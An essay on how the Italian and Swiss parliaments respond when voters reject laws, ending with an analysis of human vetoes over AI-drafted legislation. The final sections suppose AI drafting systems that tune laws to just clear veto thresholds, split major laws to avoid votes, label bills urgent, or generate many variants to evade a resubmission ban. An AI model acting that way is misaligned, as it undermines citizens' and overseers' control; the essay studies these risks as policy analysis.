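The Italian parliament can still defeat campaigners who can meet the quorum. It can cancel the referendum by repealing the law before the vote, or pass a similar law afterwards. The Swiss parliament can also pass a rejected act again, but opponents can then force another vote on it.

### Repealing the law first

Under Article 39 of Law 352, the Court of Cassation's central office halts a referendum if parliament repeals the targeted law before voting day. Campaigners sometimes gain more from this than they could from a vote. In 1978 the Constitutional Court admitted four questions, but only two reached the ballot because parliament replaced the laws targeted by the other two in May.

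One of these was the 1904 law on psychiatric hospitals. Voters could only have deleted its rules, while parliament could also write new ones on when doctors may treat someone against their will. Parliament passed the reform on 13 May, four weeks before the vote was due. Reformers led by the psychiatrist Franco Basaglia had campaigned for years to close the hospitals, so the referendum explains the law's timing better than its content.

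Three days later the Constitutional Court ruled on how far parliament may go in changing a law that faces a referendum. The case concerned the public order law, in which parliament had replaced one article in 1977. The campaigners argued that parliament could no longer interfere with a law once they had requested a referendum on it. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 68/1978* (1978) rejected this argument. Parliament can change the law at any time, even after the President has called the vote, because new problems may arise that can't wait.

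But the Court also found Article 39 partly unconstitutional. As written, it would have let parliament cancel a referendum by repealing a law and passing the same text again. Since 1978, if parliament changes only the form or the details, the referendum goes ahead on the new law. The comparison depends on what campaigners want to repeal:

- If they want to repeal a whole law, the central office compares the principles behind the old and new laws. New principles cancel the vote, even if some of the old provisions survive.
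- If they want to repeal particular provisions, the office compares the essential content of each one.

Suppose campaigners want to repeal a pollution limit of 80. Abolishing the limit would clearly cancel the vote, while changing it to 79 would not. A change to 60 could be argued either way, and the office has to decide after hearing the campaigners.

The ruling had a large effect in 2011, when campaigners wanted to repeal rules that allowed new nuclear power stations. The government issued a decree on the subject on 31 March. On 3 June, nine days before the vote, the central office moved the question to the new decree (Baldazzi 2012). Voters then repealed the new provisions.

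### Two ways around the 1978 ruling

The Court's test catches cosmetic changes, but not a real change that parliament later reverses. Ferri points out in *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore* that parliament can amend a law enough to cancel the vote and then restore the old rules. The limits on reenactment would not apply, because they take effect only after voters have repealed a provision.

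Something close to this happened with work vouchers, which employers bought to pay for casual labour. The CGIL union federation had forced a referendum on them for 28 May 2017, but in March the government abolished the vouchers by decree, so the vote was cancelled. In June parliament created a new scheme for paying casual workers. It had tighter limits than the old one, but the CGIL still considered it a betrayal, and voters had no say on whether the new limits were tight enough.

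Ferri argues that, to be consistent, the Court should stop parliament from changing or repealing a law while a referendum on it is pending. That rule would also have blocked the psychiatric reform. A better remedy would be to let parliament repeal the law but treat the repeal as if voters had approved it, so that parliament couldn't soon restore the old rules.

Early elections can also delay a referendum, but not cancel it. Law 352 suspends a pending referendum when parliament is dissolved early, and the procedure resumes only a year after the election. The early election of 1972 helped to delay the divorce referendum until 1974. Such a delay gives parliament more time to change the law, and campaigners may lose momentum in the meantime.

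### Party funding and the agriculture ministry

In April 1993 more than 90% of those voting in an Italian referendum chose to end the state's regular payments to parties' parliamentary groups. The vote left in place a separate scheme that reimbursed parties for election campaigns. Parliament rewrote that scheme in December 1993, and in 1997 it restored public funding for parties through the income tax.

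The reimbursements then grew. A 1999 law set them at 4,000 lire (about €2) per registered voter for each chamber of parliament, regardless of what the parties had spent. A 2002 law raised the rate to €1 per voter per chamber for each year of the parliamentary term. Over a full five-year term, the total for both chambers rose from about €4 per voter to €10, or nearly half a billion euros. Parliament began to phase out the payments only in 2014.

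A real reimbursement of campaign costs would have been compatible with the 1993 vote, which had left that scheme in place. But a payment unrelated to those costs is a general subsidy, which voters had rejected.

On the same day in 1993, voters also abolished the agriculture ministry. Regional councils had requested that referendum because they wanted the ministry's powers for the regions. In December, within eight months of the vote, parliament created a Ministry of Agricultural, Food and Forestry Resources. Italy still needed a minister to negotiate farm policy with its European partners, and the new law did reorganise the division of powers between the state and the regions, but it also gave the country a national agriculture ministry again, which voters had rejected.

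### Local services after 2011

In 2012, Italy's Constitutional Court for the first time struck down a law because it restored what voters had repealed. The case concerned local public services such as buses and waste collection. European law lets a municipality give such a service to a company it owns, without inviting bids, if certain conditions are met. A 2008 Italian law allowed this only in exceptional cases. Voters repealed that law in June 2011, on a turnout that met the quorum, so the less restrictive European rules applied.

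On 13 August the government issued a wide-ranging economic decree. According to its heading, Article 4 adapted the rules on local services "to the popular referendum", but it restricted direct awards even further, by ruling them out for any service worth more than €900,000 a year. Later amendments lowered this threshold to €200,000. According to the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 199/2012* (2012), the article's first seven paragraphs matched the regulation that had implemented the repealed law word for word.

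The government said it had respected the vote by leaving out water supply. This was its best argument, because the referendum campaign had been mainly about water. Ferri notes that the campaign's logo called for two "yes" votes for water as a common good. Some voters may not have realised that the question covered buses too. The Court replied that the question concerned almost all local services. The Court's approach is safer, because a parliament that could go by the campaign instead of the question could nearly always find a reason to restore part of a repealed law.

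### How long does the ban last?

The Italian constitution doesn't expressly forbid parliament from restoring a repealed law. The Court inferred the ban from Article 75, since a referendum would be pointless if parliament could cancel its effect at once. Parliament may still pass new rules on the same subject, but it may not bring back the old ones, either openly or in substance. The Court applies much the same test as in 1978, under which new rules are unlawful if they change neither the principles of the old law nor the essential content of its provisions.

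The ban ends when a change in the "political framework" or the "circumstances of fact" justifies restoring the repealed rules. The Court didn't define either phrase. It found no such change in the local services case, where the new decree came only 23 days after the result was published.

Ferri thinks a change in the political framework means a general election. This reading is reasonable, because a new governing majority had taken over in late 2011 and the Court still struck down the rules, including later amendments. But it is not certain, because the Court looked for changes during the 23 days, when the old government was still in office. If Ferri is right, the ban could last almost five years after one referendum and only a few months after another, depending on when the next election falls.

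Changes of fact could include an economic shock, a scientific discovery or new legislation that alters the effect of the old rules. Judges will find these hard to assess, because they don't know why people voted as they did. Ferri suspects the Court wanted to warn parliament to be careful rather than invite more cases.

A permanent ban on undoing a referendum result would be hard to defend, since voters can change their minds. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and parliament passed rules for new power stations about two decades and several elections later. That was long enough to justify revisiting the question, and voters rejected nuclear power again in 2011.

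Some Italian jurists object to any ban because they think it ranks a popular vote above an act of parliament, and they find no basis for that in the constitution. Ferri raises the concern that parliament might be unable to act quickly if a repeal has harmful effects that voters didn't foresee. But the Court lets parliament correct and supplement what remains of the law, so this would matter only if restoring the old rules were the only way to solve the problem.

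### Who can enforce the ban?

No Italian court automatically checks whether a new law restores one that voters repealed. The campaigners have the strongest reason to complain, but they can't bring a case. The promoters of the 1993 vote on party funding tried to challenge the 1997 law directly. The Court refused to hear them because their constitutional role had ended with the referendum.

The Court added that it could still review such a law in the ordinary way, which requires somebody else to bring the matter before it. A judge can refer a law to the Court if the outcome of a case depends on it. A region can challenge a national law directly, but normally only to defend its own powers.

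Six regions challenged the rules on local services, and five of them relied on the referendum. They had to show that the new rules hurt them as regions. They argued that the 2011 vote had given regions and municipalities more freedom to organise local services, and that the decree had taken it away. The regions would have found it much harder to make such an argument about party funding, and a taxpayer can't go to the Court merely because they object to paying for parties.

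Even a successful case takes time. When the Court announced its decision on local services in July 2012, the unlawful rules had been in force for eleven months. Campaigners can also request another referendum, but they have to collect the signatures and meet the quorum again, whereas the government had needed only a decree to introduce its rules.

Many people thought that a 1988 law on judges' liability also defied voters, who had repealed the previous rules in November 1987. Campaigners were still targeting that law when they sought another referendum in 2022.

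### Why the Swiss can try again

The Swiss parliament faces no comparable ban and can pass a rejected act again through the ordinary procedure. A ban is hardly needed, because opponents can challenge the new act before it takes effect, as they did the first, and parliament would probably lose again if it simply repeated the act. The veto is at risk when the second attempt avoids a popular vote, as when the Federal Council used its wartime powers to impose the military training that voters had rejected a year earlier.

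Schaub and Bühlmann observe that Swiss politicians often take a defeat as an instruction to find a better solution. Finding one took six decades for maternity insurance but only two years for the latest reform of company taxes.

On 7 March 2021, Swiss voters rejected an act that would have let people prove who they were online with an electronic identity (e-ID). It won 35.6% of the vote and lost in every canton. The state would have checked people's identity, but approved providers, which could be companies, cantons or municipalities, would have issued the e-ID. The committee that forced the vote objected to private companies issuing it, according to SwissCommunity's *The "electronic identity" had no chance at the ballot box* (2021).

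Three days later, members of parliament from all the main political camps proposed a state-issued e-ID that would store as little data as possible. Swissinfo's *How digital civil society helped shape the Swiss e-ID* (2025) describes how officials then involved the critics in the work. Erik Schönenberger of the Digital Society, an association that had opposed the first act, recalled that the two sides fought on Sunday and sat down together on Monday. Officials held one consultation in autumn 2021, before writing a bill, and another on the draft in June 2022.

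Parliament passed the new act in December 2024 by 170 votes to 25 in the National Council and 43 to 1 in the Council of States. Opponents forced another referendum, and on 28 September 2025 voters approved the act by 50.4%. The margin was 21,224 votes out of about 2.7 million (Bundesrat, 2026).

The federal government attributes the 2021 defeat mainly to the private issuers. The new act removed that objection, and support rose by about 15 percentage points. But almost half of those voting still rejected it, so many people had other objections, old or new. Schönenberger, who supported the new act, thought many people felt powerless in the face of digital technology.

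The government won the vote, but because the result was close, the justice minister told officials to address the opponents' main criticisms before introducing the e-ID. The government plans to require companies to declare in a public register what data they want to request and why, and the official app will warn users if a company asks for too much (Swiss federal government, *Strengthening acceptance of e-ID with additional measures*, 2026). The government has since postponed the launch to the first half of 2027 for security reasons (Hubacher, *Einführung der E-ID verzögert sich*, 2026).

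Swiss voters rejected the company tax reform in February 2017, after the left had argued that it would cost the state too much. Parliament revised the tax measures and combined them with about two billion francs a year for state pensions, and voters accepted the package in May 2019. The pension money answered the complaint that only companies would benefit, but it also meant that voters couldn't accept one half without the other. An Italian court might have refused to allow a vote on such a mixture.

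### Evasion or a fair second attempt?

Parliament must be able to return to a subject after losing a vote, because the problem that led to the law may still exist. But if people who opposed the first law for its best-known fault would find the same fault in the new one, and nothing important has changed since the vote, parliament is ignoring the result. Parliament also evades the veto if the new law takes effect before voters can stop it.

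| New law | Is the main fault still there? | Could voters stop it before it took effect? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian local services, 2011 | Yes, except for water | No | Evasion |
| Italian party funding, 1999 and 2002 | Yes, as a subsidy under another name | No | Evasion |
| Italian agriculture ministry, 1993 | Partly, since the regions' role changed | No | Closer to evasion |
| Italian casual work scheme, 2017 | Partly, since the limits were tighter | No | Disputed, as no vote took place |
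| Swiss company tax reform, 2019 | Partly, with pension money in return | Yes | Fair second attempt |
| Swiss e-ID, 2025 | No | Yes | Fair second attempt |

This test is stricter than the Constitutional Court's on party funding, because it depends on what the money was for, not which scheme paid it. It is harder to apply when opponents had conflicting reasons. After voters rejected the CO2 Act in 2021, parliament passed a new version that nobody forced to a vote. The political scientist Marc Bühlmann told Swissinfo that the Greens probably don't consider it better than the first. Parliament had answered the voters who thought the first act too strict or too expensive, but not those who thought it too weak. The new act was still a fair second attempt, because anyone who objected had 100 days to challenge it.

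## Would a human veto shape policy drafted by AI?

People wrote all the laws that Swiss and Italian voters have challenged. If AI systems drafted laws instead, people might keep only the power to reject them. An AI-drafted policy would then take effect unless enough people objected and a majority voted it down.

A human veto over AI-drafted policy is appealing because voters could reject a law that hurt them without knowing how to write a better one. If the Swiss experience carried over, the risk of rejection would also improve drafts that nobody challenged. But the Swiss and Italian evidence applies to AI only by analogy, because it concerns human lawmakers, who have something to lose when voters reject a law.

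### How much law does AI already draft?

Several governments use or plan to use AI to help draft laws and rules, but people still approve the results. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. It created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the project, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*.

The UAE was still developing the system in November 2026. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary general, said the government hoped to release it in 2027 and shorten the legislative process by up to 70% (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026). It would use existing laws, court judgments and public opinion to find legal gaps and propose drafts, which specialists would review. The cabinet has also approved an adviser made up of 32 AI assistants to analyse legislation and make recommendations to ministers (Al Amir,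 *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026).

U.S. federal agencies write detailed regulations under the laws Congress passes. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft such rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told staff that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and set a goal of 30 days from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. "We want good enough," he said. The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration for staff, however, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text.

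Other parts of the US government use similar tools. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that can pick out regulations to repeal and draft the documents. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional staff write bills with chatbots, but congressional lawyers say fixing these bills takes longer than drafting them. A 20-minute draft may therefore save much less time than it seems.

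Neither the UAE nor the US federal government lets voters strike down AI-drafted texts in a referendum, so their projects can show how AI drafting works but not how a popular veto would affect it.

### Would people still have any power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever seized power. Citizens influence a state by voting, but also because it needs them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more than voting, and that people overlook this because they have never seen a society that didn't need its citizens.

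Governments of oil-rich states depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Similarly, if AI produced most of a country's wealth and did most of its administrative work, its rulers could take power back from citizens without losing much. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

A veto works only if the authorities respect the result. In 1941, the Swiss Federal Council imposed compulsory military training even though voters had rejected it. Governments would be more tempted to ignore such votes if they no longer needed the voters' cooperation.

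The argument is theoretical and disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it, along with a similar account by Kasirzadeh, and points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Swiss history offers another reason for doubt. The Radicals accepted repeated referendum defeats in the 1880s, although they controlled parliament and the government. But the country also needed Catholic taxpayers and soldiers, so we can't tell whether a constitutional rule alone would have been enough.

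### Does a refusal cost the drafter anything?

An AI system can replace a rejected draft in minutes and has no seat in parliament to lose. In Leemann and Wasserfallen's model, a government that loses nothing when voters block a law introduces any law it favours, however unpopular.

Officials who use AI to draft policy may still fear a referendum defeat, because voters can blame them for it. But they would have put less work into each draft, so they would have less reason to spend months negotiating over it.

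Designers could also train the system to treat a refusal as a loss of whatever size they chose. In the same model, a government with support of 0.7 for a law would drop it once the chance of defeat passed two-thirds if the loss from defeat were 0.2, but once the chance passed 20% if the loss were 1.6.

However, an AI trained to avoid vetoes could succeed without giving people what they want. Suppose a measure has to raise five million francs. Taking 500 francs from each of 10,000 people might well provoke a campaign, while taking 5 francs from each of a million people probably wouldn't. Spreading the cost may be fair once. But a hundred such measures would cost each of those million people 500 francs, and none would be worth fighting on its own.

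### What if there were a hundred times as many laws?

Between 2007 and 2023, about 59 Swiss measures a year were open to an optional referendum, and opponents forced votes on about three of them. If AI drafting multiplied the number of measures by 100 and opponents still forced votes on the same share, voters would have to decide about 325 questions a year, or 81 on each of four voting days. Opponents would need more than 16 million signatures a year, about three from every eligible voter.

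Opponents could hardly keep this up. If they still managed only about three referendums a year, the share of measures they challenged would fall from 5.6% to less than 0.06%, or about one in 1,800. They would presumably pick the worst, so a very unpopular measure would still be at risk, but lawmakers would have little reason to soften the rest.

A hundredfold increase is only an illustration, and governments might use AI to write better laws instead of more laws. But when DOT's general counsel told staff, "We're flooding the zone," he was clearly thinking about quantity.

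AI might also weaken the organisations that make the threat of a Swiss referendum credible. Kulveit and colleagues expect trade unions to lose leverage if AI can do their members' jobs. A union with fewer members would also have less money and fewer volunteers to collect signatures.

### Time to object, and a law to fall back on

If an AI system can write a draft in 20 minutes, the months the Swiss allow for consultation and collecting signatures become the main delay. A process that now takes a year would take about 110 days if AI shortened it by 70%, as the UAE hopes. Waiting 100 days for signatures would then almost double that time.

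Governments would face pressure to shorten that wait or find exceptions to it, especially if rival countries didn't have one. Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to evade limits on AI to grow as those limits require giving up more benefits. They therefore regard mandatory human oversight mostly as a stopgap, though possibly an important one.

People also need to be able to live with the old law if they refuse the new one. When Swiss voters rejected the first e-ID act, they could carry on as before. This would be harder if hundreds of AI-drafted rules depended on one another. If a new benefits law worked only with a new tax database, and the state had already shut down the old one, rejecting the law might stop the payments altogether. Voters would then accept a worse proposal, as with the expiring limit in Moser's pollution example, because refusing it would leave them with even less.

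### A system that predicts voters perfectly

Swiss members of parliament misjudged support for national proposals by an average of 24 percentage points. An AI system might estimate support much more accurately, but that accuracy wouldn't necessarily help voters.

In Leemann and Wasserfallen's model, a law is safe from challenge once support for it exceeds (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the cost of a challenge. An AI system that could predict support exactly could draft every law so that its support fell just above that threshold.

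| Cost of a challenge (*c*) | A law is safe if support is above | Largest majority it could override |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | Just under 75% |
| 0.35 | 32.5% | Just under 67.5% |
| 0.1 | 45% | Just under 55% |
| 0 | 50% | None |

A government unsure of public opinion has to be more careful. With *c* at 0.5, it might drop a law with 30% support because it feared support was only 20%. With perfect information, it would know the law was safe, even though 70% of voters opposed it.

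Moser's model gives a similar result. In the earlier example, the status quo was 0 and parliament wanted 50 but didn't know the median voter's favourite value. Suppose that value is 20. Parliament proposes 50, loses the vote and is left with 0. An AI system that knew the value would propose 40, the highest value voters would accept. The median voter would gain nothing, since 0 and 40 are both 20 points from 20, but parliament would get most of what it wanted. On the earlier assumptions, with a campaign cost of 10 points, perfect information raises the average result from 37.5 to 44.

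A system with the same information but a different goal could propose 20, which is what the median voter wants. Better predictions therefore help voters only if whoever controls the system uses them to propose what voters want.

### Could AI make the veto stronger?

AI could help voters most by making laws easier to challenge. An AI assistant could read every new law, tell people which ones affected them, put opponents in touch with one another and help them campaign. If this cut *c* from 0.5 to 0.1, the largest majority that a law could override would fall from almost 75% to less than 55%. The assistant would also make thousands of laws a year more manageable, because people wouldn't have to read them all themselves.

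An assistant could also correct mistakes like those many Swiss voters made about the CO2 Act. A voter could ask how the flight tax and the refund would affect their own household instead of relying on a general booklet.

AI could also help drafters find objections early. US agencies already use it to read public comments on proposed rules. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a rule. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, these comments often come too late to make much difference because agencies have essentially finished the rule before asking for them. An AI system could check many versions of a rule against likely objections before officials commit to one.

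Objections that are easy to produce are also easy to fake. An air pollution authority in Southern California received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the plan. Skerry describes the case in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes AI in rulemaking. The comments may not have caused the decision, but they must have made it harder to tell how many real people objected. Swiss signatures are harder to fake because municipalities check them, and even if forged signatures forced a referendum, real voters would still decide it.

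People who used an AI assistant to check AI-drafted laws would also have to trust the assistant. If the same company supplied the assistant and the drafting system, both might miss the same fault. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent a person's interests, and requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand. They doubt that direct democracy alone would be enough, because AI could also change the culture that shapes voters' opinions.

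### Do people check what AI writes?

A human veto offers little protection if people approve drafts without examining them. In December 2025 the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, told ChatGPT to turn another local government's proposed rules on data centres into an ordinance for Kingsland. The city council later passed it unanimously. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, quotes a council member who called it "really good work" without knowing who had put it together. Residents became angry after a landowner tried to rezone about 700 acres for a technology park with room for data centres.

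One small city is weak evidence about how people review AI drafts, and councils approved human drafts without much scrutiny long before ChatGPT. But a large number of drafts would probably reduce scrutiny further. Swiss voters follow parliament's advice more closely on days with several questions than on days with only one.

Some rules and proposals require people to check AI drafts properly. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate any AI results used in a final document. Public Citizen goes further and rejects any AI-written rule unless people have fully verified its factual and moral basis. Skerry cites a legal argument that US law may already require substantial human involvement in rulemaking.

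These requirements are sensible, but meeting them uses up some of the time AI saves. Skerry expects proper checking to often take longer than having experts do the work themselves, much as the congressional lawyers found with bills. Officials under pressure to finish a rule in 30 days have a reason to check less.

Critics may also find it hard to learn how a rule came about. DOT's policy is to delete AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have saved them as official records. If opponents had 100 days to challenge such a rule, they could see the final text but perhaps not the prompts used to draft it.

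Al Hammadi has proposed a different safeguard for AI decisions about individuals. If an AI agent handled a business licence application, the applicant should be able to find out who was responsible and object to a mistaken or biased decision. This would help applicants the system treated unfairly, but not a majority that disliked the licensing law itself.

### When should silence count as consent?

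The Swiss practice of treating silence as consent is reasonable for 59 measures a year, because parties and interest groups can follow them all. With 5,900 measures a year, silence might only mean that nobody had noticed them.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration body promoting AI in government, proposed a similar default for officials at the US housing department, HUD. Its SweetREX tool would recommend whether to keep or delete each housing regulation. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes instructions that made the proposed deletions "the default case" and asked staff to note any disagreement in a spreadsheet. Documents released by HUD (2026) describe a process in which lawyers would select which arguments from public comments to use, and the tool would email them a final rule within minutes. It is unclear whether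 HUD ever used the tool.

People couldn't vote on every law if AI produced thousands a year. A country could require votes on the most important ones, as Switzerland does for constitutional amendments, and let the others take effect unless someone objected. But somebody would have to decide which laws were important. If the AI that drafted the laws decided, it could avoid a vote by splitting a major law into many minor ones.

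An Italian-style right to repeal laws already in force would be a useful addition. Kingsland residents objected when they saw what somebody wanted to build, and by then a 100-day deadline might have passed. Without a deadline, people could wait to see which of the thousands of laws caused trouble. They would still need to act before the state or companies had spent too much on the new rules to go back.

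Capping the number of laws that could take effect each year would protect voters' attention more directly, but it would remove much of the speed that makes AI drafting attractive.

### Turnout, emergencies and second attempts

Italy's turnout quorum would be a poor choice for a veto over AI-drafted laws. Few people would answer dozens of questions on one ballot, and a government with a system that predicted turnout well would know when its supporters should stay at home to keep the vote below the quorum. Without a quorum, a small group might defeat a law that most people had ignored, but the government could at least draft a replacement quickly.

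Fast drafting also weakens the case for long emergency exceptions. Switzerland allows urgent acts partly because ordinary lawmaking is slow. If AI could draft a permanent replacement in a day, emergency rules could expire sooner, though people would still need time to collect signatures and hold a vote. A court or parliament should decide what counts as an emergency, because a drafting system whose goal was to get laws passed would have an incentive to label every bill urgent.

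The rules on resubmission would need the biggest change. Drafting and negotiating a new version of a rejected Swiss act usually takes years, but an AI system could write ten versions in an afternoon, at 20 minutes each. Opponents who paid for their signatures might have to spend 300,000 francs on each version, or three million in total. The government would need to win only one of the ten votes, and opponents with a 90% chance of winning each vote would have a 35% chance of winning all ten.

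Italy bans parliament from restoring what voters have repealed, but AI could produce many variations to find how closely a new law can resemble the repealed one. A fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce, but it would also delay real improvements, such as the second Swiss e-ID act. The rule could let the government try again sooner if the new version went to a vote automatically, so that opponents didn't have to collect signatures again.
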